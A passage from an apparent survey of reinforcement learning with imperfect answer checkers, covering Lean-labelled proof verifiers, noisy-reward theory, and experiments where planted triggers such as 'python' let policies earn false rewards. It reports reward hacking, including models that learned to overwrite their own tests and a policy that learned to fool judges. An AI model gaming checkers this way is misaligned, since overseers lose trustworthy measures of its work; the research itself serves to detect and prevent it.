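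r = 0.7 × R(step) + 0.3 × 1[the verdict is right]

where the last term is 0.3 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. If the proof is correct, R(step) is 1 when the verifier labels every step correct and 0 otherwise. If the proof contains an error,

R(step) = Rc × Ri

where Rc is the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct, and Ri is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect.

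The paper's example is a six-step proof in which the fifth step makes an unjustified claim, so steps 5 and 6 count as incorrect. A verifier that flags only step 6 labels all four correct steps and half of the incorrect ones correctly, so its reward is 0.7 × (1 × 0.5) + 0.3 = 0.65. If it flagged steps 4, 5 and 6 instead, it would label three of the four correct steps and both incorrect ones correctly, for a reward of 0.825. Labelling every step incorrect would earn only the 0.3 for the verdict, and labelling every step correct would earn nothing. Multiplying the two fractions thus discourages the behaviour that nearly ruined *RL Tango*, whose verifier learned to write "incorrect" every time.

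It doesn't fully remove the difficulty shortcut that Shi and Jin had tried to close for Heimdall. Each theorem in the dataset has only one proof, so the verifier never sees a correct and an incorrect proof of the same theorem. About 75% of the proofs from one of the two main sources of theorems are incorrect, compared with 6% from the other, so a verifier could guess many verdicts just by recognising the source. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues countered this by repeating the rarer kind of proof within each source until correct and incorrect proofs were equally common. A verifier could still exploit differences in difficulty within a source, but it earns only 0.3 for correctly rejecting a flawed proof unless it also locates the error.

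### Lean labels against human labels

The main comparison used three copies of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, each trained for 500 updates with the same settings. One was trained on the Lean labels to verify, and another was trained for the same task on the human step labels in PRM800K. The third was trained to solve problems and was rewarded by a final-answer checker. The researchers also prompted four much stronger commercial models to do the same verification task without training them.

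| Model | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Trained to solve problems | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Trained on PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Trained on Lean labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.7 | 83.1 | 84.9 | 48.6 | 80.7 |
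| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 47.6 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3 | 85.5 | 79.8 | 47.1 | 83.2 |

LeanPRM-Bench contains 200 held-out proofs, and a verifier gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly. Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench use balanced accuracy, the average of a verifier's accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on incorrect ones. ProcessBench uses F1, and PRMBench measures how often the verifier finds the first error.

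The Lean labels produced a better verifier than the human labels on four of the five benchmarks. Training the model to solve problems raised its own accuracy from 30.0% to 47.5% but didn't make it a better verifier.

On ProcessBench, the verifier trained on PRM800K scored 8.1 points higher than the one trained on Lean labels, which barely improved on the untrained model. ProcessBench consists of short solutions similar to those in PRM800K. It also counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution invalid, whereas the Lean labels mark the first step that lacks a justification. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues think this difference explains most of the gap, though they haven't tested it directly.

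The selection test used 30 olympiad-level problems, each with about 33 human-graded proofs. For each problem, 16 proofs were drawn, and one was picked at random from those the verifier accepted. The pick was correct 35.9% of the time with the verifier trained on Lean labels and 33.2% with the one trained on PRM800K, compared with 32.4% when picking at random from all 16. The PRM800K verifier accepted about 79% of all proofs, although only 30% were correct, so its acceptance was weak evidence that a proof was correct. The Lean-trained verifier's gain of 3.5 points over random picking is small, and even this verifier is far from reliable on olympiad proofs.

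The commercial models do much better on this kind of material, scoring 14 to 19 points higher than the small verifier on IMO-GradingBench. The small verifier matches them only on PRMBench, where all the scores are close together, and on LeanPRM-Bench, which comes from the same pipeline as the verifier's training data. Doubling the verifier's size to 8 billion parameters raised its score on LeanPRM-Bench only from 74.7 to 75.0.

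### Sound steps labelled incorrect

In one of the paper's examples, a correct proof gets wrong labels. The theorem is that if d divides n, then 2ᵈ − 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1. For example, when d = 2 and n = 6, 3 divides 63. The model's third step uses the general fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, from which the result follows directly. But the code for that step cited the library theorem in a form that Lean didn't accept, so the pipeline marked the third step and the two after it as incorrect.

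The class filter kept this proof out of the final dataset. To find out how common such cases were, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran two audits in which Claude Opus 5 judged proofs without seeing their labels. In the first, run before the filter was applied, Claude disputed 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct and found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

In the second audit, Opus 5 judged individual steps that the pipeline had flagged as the first error, 30 from each of six classes.

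| Class of error | Flagged steps that Opus 5 found sound | In the final dataset? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rewrite direction | 28 of 30 | no |
| Theorem misapplied | 26 of 30 | no |
| Other code failures | 26 of 30 | no |
| Misused automation | 23 of 30 | no |
| Unjustified assumption | 13 of 30 | yes |
| Invalid inequality bound | 13 of 30 | yes |

These results led the researchers to remove the four code classes. But the filter left a lot of noise, because the auditor found that 43% of the flagged steps in each of the two largest remaining classes were sound. The researchers attribute this mostly to the second model call, which mistook sound steps for mathematical errors when their code had failed for formal reasons.

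The two classes account for about half of the errors in the final dataset. If these rates hold there, roughly a fifth of its "incorrect" proofs have a sound step marked as their first error, even if every label in the smaller classes is right. This estimate is rough because, with only 30 steps per class, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 61%. Each false label also makes every later step count as incorrect.

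The kernel checks the code exactly, but the label on the prose also depends on how well one model wrote Lean without feedback and how well another interpreted any failure. As with answer matching, the errors are mostly false negatives. A proof rarely compiles by accident, so the "correct" labels are much more reliable than the "incorrect" ones. Still, a text search found a training proof labelled correct that contained `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts in place of a proof.

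The auditor was a language model from the same family as the models that wrote the proofs, and no person checked its decisions. It may have overestimated the noise by overlooking real gaps. The related model Claude Opus 4.8 accepted most of the invalid proofs in Kong and colleagues' benchmark. One proof in LeanPRM-Bench relies on a complicated counting argument without working it out. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted every step, but Lean rejected the one containing that argument, and the researchers agree that the text doesn't justify it. Opus 5 may have missed similar gaps in some of the steps it found sound.

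The noise also makes scores on LeanPRM-Bench hard to interpret, because the same pipeline produced its labels. In one set of runs, all four commercial models mislabelled the same 26 of its 200 proofs. Some of these cases depend on the pipeline's conventions. For example, one proof stops well short of its conclusion, after a nineteenth step that introduces a name for a sum. The models were wrong to accept this proof as complete. But to match the label, a model that noticed the gap would also have to know that the pipeline marks the last step of an unfinished proof as incorrect, even if that step only introduces a name.

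False labels could also help explain the weak result on ProcessBench. In a longer training run, the verifier flagged a step before the true first error in 158 cases at an early checkpoint, 236 at a later one and 379 at the last. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest that it had learned a stricter standard of justification. Training on sound steps labelled "incorrect" would also make it flag steps too soon, and nobody has examined these cases to see which explanation is right.

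The labels are clearly useful, since the verifier also improved on proofs that people had graded, but we don't know how much of the improvement is due to Lean. PRM800K contains solutions to problems with final answers, so the verifier trained on Lean labels also had the advantage of training on proofs. The researchers acknowledge that they did not separate the two effects by training a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a language model. They also note that Claude made all the mistakes in the dataset, so a verifier trained on them may miss kinds of error that Claude seldom makes.

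### Training on formal steps

A formal tool's verdict applies directly to formal text, so a developer could train a verifier on formal steps and avoid the noise that comes from linking verdicts to prose. Early work with Lean did not test whether such a verifier can also judge ordinary language. Lu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4*, trained a step verifier on Lean's feedback, but they used it to improve models that translate mathematics into Lean. They also show that machine translation from Lean into prose is unreliable, since human experts passed 72% of the 60 translations they checked.

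Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the transfer to ordinary language in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, using a method called FoVer. Half of their 40,000 labelled steps come from logic puzzles checked by Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. The other half come from formal proofs about grade-school maths problems, checked by Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean.

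Suppose a puzzle gives three facts: "if A then B", "if B then C", and A. A model first infers B from A and "if A then B". Z3 searches for a case in which both premises are true and B is false, finds none, and the step gets the label "correct". The model then infers C from B and "if A then B", when it should have used "if B then C". Z3 finds a counterexample, in which A and B are true and C is false, so the step gets the label "incorrect". Because Z3 tests each step separately, steps after a mistake can still be labeled correct, whereas LeanPRM labels them all incorrect.

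Kamoi and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on these labels and tested them on ordinary-language solutions from ProcessBench. They measured how often a verifier scores a randomly chosen correct step above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%. The rate rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for one model and from 75.9% to 85.8% for the other. The gains were much smaller when the verifiers chose the best of seven solutions. Average accuracy on four maths benchmarks then rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with one verifier and from 64.8% to 66.2% with the other.

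FoVer shows that a verifier can learn something about informal reasoning from exact labels on formal reasoning. But its maths problems are at grade-school level, and the comparison models in these tests had no verifier training. LeanPRM covers harder proofs written in ordinary language, but its labels are noisier. The two papers score ProcessBench differently and start from different models, so their results don't show which approach is better.

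### Checking the majority answer in Lean

In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) used Lean to reward a policy on maths problems without reference answers. They didn't train a verifier, but they measured how accurate the resulting labels are. The policy writes eight solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer becomes the candidate. One language model translates the problem and this answer into a Lean statement, a second checks the translation, and a third tries up to 16 times to prove the statement. If Lean accepts a proof, the solutions with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

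Of the answers that this process accepted, 84.5% were correct, compared with 75.9% of those accepted by a 72-billion-parameter model that judged the answers without Lean. The Lean process accepted 88.0% of the correct answers and the model accepted 96.1%, so using Lean reduced false positives but increased false negatives.

The kernel accepts only valid proofs, yet about 15% of the accepted answers were wrong. Chen and colleagues trace these errors to the steps before the proof. Suppose a problem asks for the smallest number with some property, and the policy answers 12 when the correct answer is 6. If the translation leaves out "smallest", the third model can prove that 12 has the property, and the wrong answer receives a reward. The model that checks translations should catch this, but on one standard test set, only 87.7% of the translations it approved were faithful.

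A translation that compiles but changes the meaning of the problem can lead to a false reward. The researchers argue that failed translations are harmless because they produce no proof and so no false reward, but this is true only of translations that don't compile. Unfaithful translations could matter more on difficult problems. The share of problems for which the first model produced a statement that compiled fell from 95.4% on MATH problems to 66.7% on AIME 2025, and even a statement that compiles may not be faithful.

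When Lean can't confirm the majority answer, the reward favours the more popular of the remaining answers. For example, if five solutions agree on an unconfirmed answer, two give a second answer and one gives a third, the paper's formula gives each of the five about −0.002, each of the two 0.108 and the last one −0.204. The policy therefore moves towards the second answer, which hasn't been verified either. Even so, a 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 43.9% across nine benchmarks, the same as one trained on reference answers. With the language-model judge, the average was 41.6%. Rewarding the majority answer even when Lean couldn't confirm it lowered the average to 34.2%.

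In the worst case, the Lean process added about 200 seconds to a training step that otherwise took 100, while the judge added 80. The added time falls as training continues because the system stores its verdicts and reuses them.

### How much mathematics can be stated in Lean

Lean can label a proof only if someone can state the theorem in Lean. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, tested how often this is possible for current research. They examined all 207 papers that this leading journal had published since 2020 and rated each from 1 to 5 for how hard its main results are to state in Lean. A rating of 1 means that Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, already contains every definition needed, while a rating of 5 means that adding the missing definitions would be a major research project. Over ten months,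 they stated the main results of 50 papers in Lean, including 36 of the 40 rated 1 but none of the 74 rated 4 or 5.

Lean's coverage of mathematics varies greatly between subjects. The researchers were able to state in Lean the main results of 8 of 13 papers in combinatorics and 20 of 50 in number theory, but only 2 of 29 on partial differential equations and none of 16 on topological and Lie groups. They say theorems in several fields, including symplectic and Riemannian geometry, are often essentially impossible to state in Lean at present.

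Even experts make mistakes in these statements. Browning and colleagues reviewed all 50 by hand and then had language models audit them, which revealed errors in 11. In 7 others, the published theorem lacked a necessary assumption. For example, one paper bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ without excluding ℓ = 1, where the logarithm is zero. FormalConjectures, another collection of Lean statements, had 3,604 entries by October 2026 and had received 511 corrections of this kind.

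Proving the statements was less of an obstacle. Less than seven weeks after the 50 went onto a public leaderboard, AI systems had supplied accepted proofs for 40. The submitters followed no common rules, and some may have used the proofs in the published papers, so this shows that systems can formalise known arguments, but not that they can find new ones.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, many of them with Lean proofs. Even with a Lean proof, a reader still has to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. The other manuscripts need a judge that can read ordinary mathematical prose. LeanPRM aims to train such judges, but nearly all its theorems come from two collections of competition-style problems. Nobody has shown that a verifier trained on them can assess research mathematics.

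## Experiments that plant errors in the checker

When a policy trains against a natural checker, researchers usually can't tell how many of the rewards are false, because that requires a better checker. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o's verdicts for this, but a policy might fool GPT-4o too. Other researchers start with a task that a program can check perfectly and damage a copy of the program in a known way. The policy trains on the damaged copy's verdicts, while the intact program records how many solutions are correct.

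Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random errors from systematic ones. The probability of a random error depends only on whether the solution is correct. The probability of a systematic error also depends on the problem or on other features of the solution, such as whether it contains a certain word. Only systematic errors let a policy get more false rewards or fewer false rejections by changing how it writes.

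### How random errors weaken the reward

If a checker has a false-positive rate of ρ⁺ and a false-negative rate of ρ⁻, a correct solution earns an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻ and an incorrect one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is

J = (1 − ρ⁻) − ρ⁺ = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

Statisticians call J Youden's index. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward, which cancels whatever correct and incorrect solutions earn in common and leaves only J to distinguish them.

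Gupta and Joshi give error rates for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The last column of the table assumes that half the solutions are correct. It shows the gap between the average scores of correct and incorrect solutions after GRPO also divides by the standard deviation.

| Checker | False positives | False negatives | J | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 1 | 2.00 |
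| Rules | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 | 1.80 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.502 | 1.02 |

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies for a whole training run. If p is the share of the policy's solutions to a problem that are wrong, then in their simplest model p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J / σ) p² (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines the direction. When J is positive, wrong solutions die out. When J is zero, nothing changes systematically. When J is negative, as it would be for a checker that accepts 60% of wrong solutions and only 30% of correct ones, wrong solutions take over. The size of J affects only the speed, and Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps at J = 0.5 as with a perfect checker.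 The equation also shows that a policy which never solves a problem (p = 1) can't learn to, however good the checker is.

All of this assumes that the checker's errors depend only on whether the solution is correct. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. They warn that real errors can violate it, since certain phrases make a language model more likely to accept a wrong answer. If the language model in the table accepted every solution with a particular opening, J would be zero among those solutions, even though it is 0.502 overall.

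### Training with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs. As predicted, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. At J = 0.3, the model reached 16.0% accuracy when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors. But *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* cites an experiment on GSM8K in which false negatives did more harm, so it is unclear which kind of random error is worse.

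Some policies improve even when a surprising share of their rewards are wrong. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, so that correct solutions earned 0 and incorrect ones earned 1. Both error rates were therefore 0.4, and J was 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, close to the 75.85% it reached with correct rewards. When the rewards on half the questions were reversed, J was zero and the model learned nothing.

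Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed. J was 0.4, so the theory predicts only slower learning. The theory describes the average effect of many small updates on a simplified policy and leaves out whatever made this model more fragile than Qwen.

The effect of checker errors also depends on training settings. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The policy then settles where the penalty balances the reward. A smaller J weakens the reward, so the policy settles at a lower accuracy, and more training doesn't necessarily close the gap. In one set of experiments with such a penalty and a fixed training length, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. The experiments left out clipping, a standard limit on how much a single update can change the policy, which may explain part of the loss.

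### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know both error rates, they can adjust the rewards so that the errors cancel on average. Cai and colleagues replace the observed reward r with

(r − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

With the language model's error rates from the table, an accepted solution gets a reward of 1.32 and a rejected one gets −0.67. The model accepts 83.8% of correct solutions, so their rewards average 1, while those of incorrect solutions average 0, just as with a perfect checker. The adjustment has to come after GRPO's rescaling, which would otherwise undo it. The adjustment also divides by J, so the adjusted rewards become large and erratic when J is small.

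Their other method needs only the false-negative rate, ρ⁻. It gives accepted solutions a weight of ρ⁻ and rejected ones ρ⁻ − 1. For the rule-based checker in the table, these weights are 0.104 and −0.896. The weights for correct solutions average zero, because the rare large penalty cancels the frequent small reward. The weights for incorrect solutions average −J, so on average the policy learns only by moving away from wrong solutions.

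To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck a random sample of the rejected solutions. Suppose the rules accept 880 solutions and reject 1,000, and the language model overturns 12 of 100 sampled rejections. That implies that about 120 of the rejected solutions are correct. Together with the 880 accepted solutions, that makes about 1,000 correct solutions, so the false-negative rate is about 12%.

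According to Gupta and Joshi, this method raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when the planted false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real checkers, the gains over a rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The method failed when the reference answers were mistakes that the model itself tended to make, even when it used the true error rates. Nobody has tested either correction against false positives that a policy can trigger.

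### One word that earns a reward

Egashira and colleagues planted errors of that kind. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 = 79.637. Training ran for up to 500 steps with four solutions per problem. Both models started with about 20% of answers correct and reached about 90% with an accurate checker.

One version of the damaged checker accepted any solution containing the word "python", and another accepted any containing "Certainly". Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 0.6% with "python" and 64.3% with "Certainly", compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker.

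The difference came from what the models wrote along with each word. The policy opened with "Certainly" and then did the arithmetic properly, but with "python" it wrote a short program and made up the output, because it had no way to run code. One such solution to the problem above gave −33.054 as the answer. The false reward for "python" therefore reinforced a way of answering that almost never works. Natural errors can have a similar effect. In one experiment in the survey, a language-model judge was susceptible to stock openings, and 94.26% of the policy's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:".

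Other planted false positives came from accepting answers within a set percentage of the correct one. Within about 50 steps nearly every solution earned a reward, so the policy had almost nothing left to learn from and its accuracy levelled off. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range by allowing errors on only one side. If the correct answer is 100, for instance, the checker might accept 100 to 110 instead of 90 to 110. Although this checker makes fewer errors at the start, it produced worse policies, especially with OLMo, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

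False negatives were much less harmful. The most extreme version of the checker rejected every answer written in English, including, at first, nearly all the correct ones. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo filled its solutions with repeated English words, which the language-identification program misclassified. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

### Predicting the damage

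To explain why some triggers cause collapse and others only a plateau, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They score each solution as GRPO would with a perfect checker, and average the scores of the solutions that contain the trigger:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over solutions y that contain t

Suppose two of four solutions are correct and score +1, while the other two score −1. If "Certainly" appears in both correct solutions and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. If "python" appears in one correct solution and both wrong ones, its conditional advantage is about −0.33.

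The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. The outcome depended on the conditional advantage and on how often the policy used the phrase before training:

- A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse.
- A common phrase with a positive one usually led to a plateau.
- A rare phrase with a positive one could still spread, because the policy learned it along with correct solutions.
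- A rare phrase with a negative one became rarer still and did no harm.

Gupta and Joshi summarise the rule by saying that the loss of accuracy follows the product of the conditional advantage and the initial frequency. They also report that the policy did not learn to exploit a false positive that fired only half the time. They attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low.

A developer can use the rule only with a trusted checker, because the conditional advantage depends on which solutions are really correct. The checker could be slow or expensive, though, because a sample of the untrained policy's solutions is enough to estimate the advantage. The developer must also know which trigger to look for.

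Training on a few examples of cheating can make a model cheat some of the time before reinforcement learning begins. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which the policy could overwrite its own tests. Six models were first trained to imitate solutions, 1.2% of which cheated in this way. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real accuracy collapsed. Two of the eight models without this exposure also learned to cheat, and their accuracy levelled off.

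### How much trusted checking is enough

Egashira and colleagues also replaced the damaged checker with the accurate one on some steps. Using the accurate checker once every ten steps turned most plateaus into delays. With "python", this only slowed the collapse, and they had to use the accurate checker on every second step to prevent it.

In most cases the policy kept writing the trigger even then, but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. Once every solution contains the trigger, the damaged checker gives them all the same reward, so the policy learns only from the steps that use the accurate checker.

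Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that dealing with a checker's false positives requires some outside information about correctness. Two tasks could have the same problems and the same checker, but with every accepted solution correct in one task and some wrong in the other. The policy writes the same solutions and earns the same rewards in both, so the training records are identical. A program that uses only those records therefore can't tell whether there are false positives, and it can't guarantee to reduce them without also discouraging correct solutions.

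Rising rewards can therefore hide falling accuracy. For example, if the checker's acceptance rate rises from 50% to 60% while the share of accepted solutions that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%, the policy's real accuracy drops from 45% to 42%.

Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted solutions to find out which are correct. They use the audit results to add a correction to each update, which makes correct solutions more likely and accepted errors less likely. The correction works only if it outweighs the effect of the false rewards. In an experiment with a language model, reward rose as correctness fell, and the correction reversed the decline in correctness. Their theory assumes a fixed checker that never rejects a correct solution, so it doesn't cover the false negatives common in answer matching.

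### Errors shared across problems

Zhang's leaky unit tests hardly harmed a policy, perhaps because each gap helped the policy on only one task. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested this idea in *Wrong the Same Way* with a tiny model that multiplies single digits. There are 64 problems and 100 possible answers, so the researchers could calculate the probability of every answer at every step.

The checker accepted the correct answer and exactly one wrong answer to each problem, so the false-positive rate stayed the same and only the number of problems that shared a wrong answer varied. For example, the checker might also accept 11 for all 64 problems, or a different wrong answer for each.

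Before training, about 12.8% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, this share fell to 2.5% after training, and accuracy reached 97.4%. When all the problems had the same wrong answer, it averaged 16.0% after training, and accuracy was 84.0%.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model using one set of weights for every problem. If the checker accepts 11 on only one problem, the reward there makes 11 slightly more likely on all of them, but penalties on the other 63 make it less likely again. If the checker accepts 11 on every problem, no penalties counteract the reward. When the researchers gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing the error no longer mattered.

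When all the problems shared the error, the final share of wrong answers ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs, and the median of 11% was slightly below the starting level. Whether training increased or reduced this share also depended on the learning rate. But shared errors led to worse results than unshared ones at every learning rate at which training was stable. Two repairs to the checker that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart, so developers should first repair the errors that a model can repeat on many problems.

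The model has only about 100,000 parameters, and Li and colleagues present their explanation of earlier studies as a hypothesis. That explanation does fit both Zhang's result and the collapse with "python", a word that works on every problem.

### Testing the checker before training

The experiments in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* suggest that developers can predict the type of failure but not its size. The task is to explain why a program allowed or blocked an action by naming the features that mattered, such as the tool or the user's role. There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so another program can work out exactly which features determined each decision.

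One damaged checker tested only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. This rule never penalizes extra features, and the policy learned to pad its explanations, naming eight features in one case where three mattered. Its reward reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Policies trained on the exact score reached 0.871 on average. Nearly every solution passed another checker that tested only the decision, so 137 of the 150 training steps had no effect.

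Before training, the researchers measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations, and whether its scores were too high or too low on average. These two measurements, together with a short trial run to see how often all the rewards were equal, predicted which type of failure would follow. The padding checker did harm in all ten repeat runs, but the amount of harm varied too much to predict. The measurements also require an exact score to compare with, which most tasks don't have.

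Fuzzing takes fewer resources. Software engineers use it to find bugs by feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied it to checkers for maths answers, code and tool calls (a model's structured requests to other software). It compared the verdicts of a deliberately flawed version and a strict version of each checker on generated answers. The flawed maths checker accepted 83.2% of incorrect answers because it took the first number in the text as the final answer. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 23.3%, and also tightening the numerical tolerance reduced it to zero.

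Ray also tested Math-Verify, which accepted 10 of 60 answers that his strict rules count as wrong. All ten gave the correct number in a sentence but didn't mark it as the final answer, so a more lenient designer might call them correct. A stricter checker based on SymPy rejected all 60, but it could parse only 76% of the test answers, compared with 90% for Math-Verify. Removing false positives can thus create false negatives on formats the checker can no longer parse.

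In all 100 trials, an automated search found an exploitable error in the careless maths checker within four queries. Ray trained no language models, and the search chose from a fixed set of answer templates, so the result shows only that such errors are easy to find once someone has written a template for them. Fuzzing would have caught "python" only if one of the test inputs contained the word.

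### Gains from random rewards

Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The policy should have learned nothing from random rewards, because they carry no information and J is therefore zero. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, an exam held too recently for the model to have seen its problems.

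Researchers disagree about what causes these gains. One explanation is that clipping favours answers the model already tends to give, and that Qwen often reasons in code, which works well on these problems. Another is that Qwen had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.60% of them, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that the models could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Other researchers argue that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains, which they also found with some models outside the Qwen family. They attribute the gains to the model's strength.

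A rising benchmark score doesn't prove that the checker was informative. A run with random rewards shows how much of the rise would have happened anyway. This matters for most of the evidence on flawed checkers, because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that train a policy use a Qwen model. The experiment with 40% of rewards reversed used a Qwen2.5 model and MATH-500, so memorisation may have helped there too.

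### From policies to judges

All the planted-error experiments above train policies, or simple stand-ins for them, on a flawed checker's rewards. None trains a verifier on the flawed labels, and the effect on a verifier could be quite different.

Random errors are probably the easier case. A verifier trained with the cross-entropy loss learns to estimate how often solutions like the one in front of it are labelled "correct". If such a solution has a probability c of really being correct, that estimate is

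ρ⁺ + J × c

With the language model's error rates from the table, a solution that is 90% likely to be correct would score 0.79 and one that is 20% likely would score 0.44. The scores are wrong as probabilities, but their order is right, so best-of-N would still choose the better solution. The verifier needs more data, though, to learn the smaller difference between them. This fits a direct test in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, where the step verifier lost less than three points when researchers added 20% false "correct" labels. Developers train most verifiers that output a score by supervised learning, where correcting the loss for known error rates is an established method, as Cai and colleagues note.

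Systematic errors in a checker are likely to harm a verifier in cases where they don't harm a policy. A policy can avoid false negatives by changing how it writes, as the Qwen model did when it switched to Chinese. A verifier can't do this because it doesn't choose the solutions it judges. If a checker labels every English solution "incorrect", the verifier will learn to reject English solutions.

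A rare trigger with a negative conditional advantage is also harmless to a policy, which soon stops producing it. But suppose 2% of a verifier's training solutions contain made-up Python output, and the checker labels all of them "correct". The verifier trains on these solutions however poor they are, and can learn to approve the pattern. A policy later trained against this verifier could exploit the error, even if the policy that wrote the training solutions never would have. So the rule that predicts damage to policies can't identify which label errors are safe for a verifier.

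Lightman and colleagues' controlled comparison supports the concern about systematic errors, since labels that accepted faulty reasoning when the final answer was right produced a worse verifier. The comparison measured how well each verifier chose among solutions, not whether a policy could exploit the verifier. Researchers could test for exploitation more directly on the arithmetic task by training one verifier on exact labels and another on the "python" checker's labels for the same solutions, then training a policy against each.

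## Taking automatic checks beyond maths and code

The checkers described so far mark maths answers, programs and formal proofs. People want language models to do many other kinds of work, and a program can mark that work only under three conditions:

- Someone has stated what counts as correct, for instance as a reference answer, a set of tests or a formal statement.
- A procedure can apply that criterion cheaply enough to mark thousands of solutions.
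- The solutions that meet the criterion are the ones people want.

A criterion can be exact and easy to apply and still leave out something people care about. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, trained a model for English and eight Indian languages by reinforcement learning on four kinds of automatically checked task. Its scores in maths, graduate-level science and instruction following rose. But the rewards did not require the model to answer in the language requested, and on a test of finding answers in Indian-language passages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. The model could apparently still read the passages, because its accuracy on answers in the right script roughly doubled, though those may have been the easier ones. In a separate, unreleased version, a reward for using the right language got the model to answer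 in the requested language again.

The table applies the three conditions to seven domains.

| Domain | Stated criterion | Cheap procedure | Agreement with what people want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | Reference answer | Rules, or an answer-matching model | Close for answers, looser for reasoning |
| Research proofs | Formal statement, in fields where Lean has the definitions | Lean's kernel, once a formal proof exists | Close if the statement is faithful |
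| Programs | Tests | Running the tests | Partial, because tests miss some wrong programs |
| Structured agent tasks | Known correct sequence of actions | Comparing actions, with a model for free text | Close if only one outcome is acceptable |
| Science questions | Expert's reference answer | Rules for short answers, a model for the rest | Close for settled facts |
| Medical advice | List of points a good answer should cover | A language model applies the list | Partial, because the list omits many faults |
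| Essays | None that readers agree on | None, only a judge's opinion | Uncertain |

Most domains contain some tasks that have a reference answer and some that don't. In medicine, a question about the normal range of a blood test has one, but a patient's question about what to do next usually doesn't.

For essays, researchers can check a judge only against other judges. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a policy trained against a judge that writes out its reasoning also learned to fool a second judge, which the researchers had used as their standard. The policy won 89.6% of its comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. In maths, a reference answer would have exposed such a policy.

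### Exam questions with expert answers

Exams supply criteria for checking answers in many subjects, because examiners have already written the correct answers. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used two Chinese question collections, translated into English by a language model. One has 773,000 school maths questions from educational websites. The other, ExamQA, has 638,000 college-level questions in at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics.

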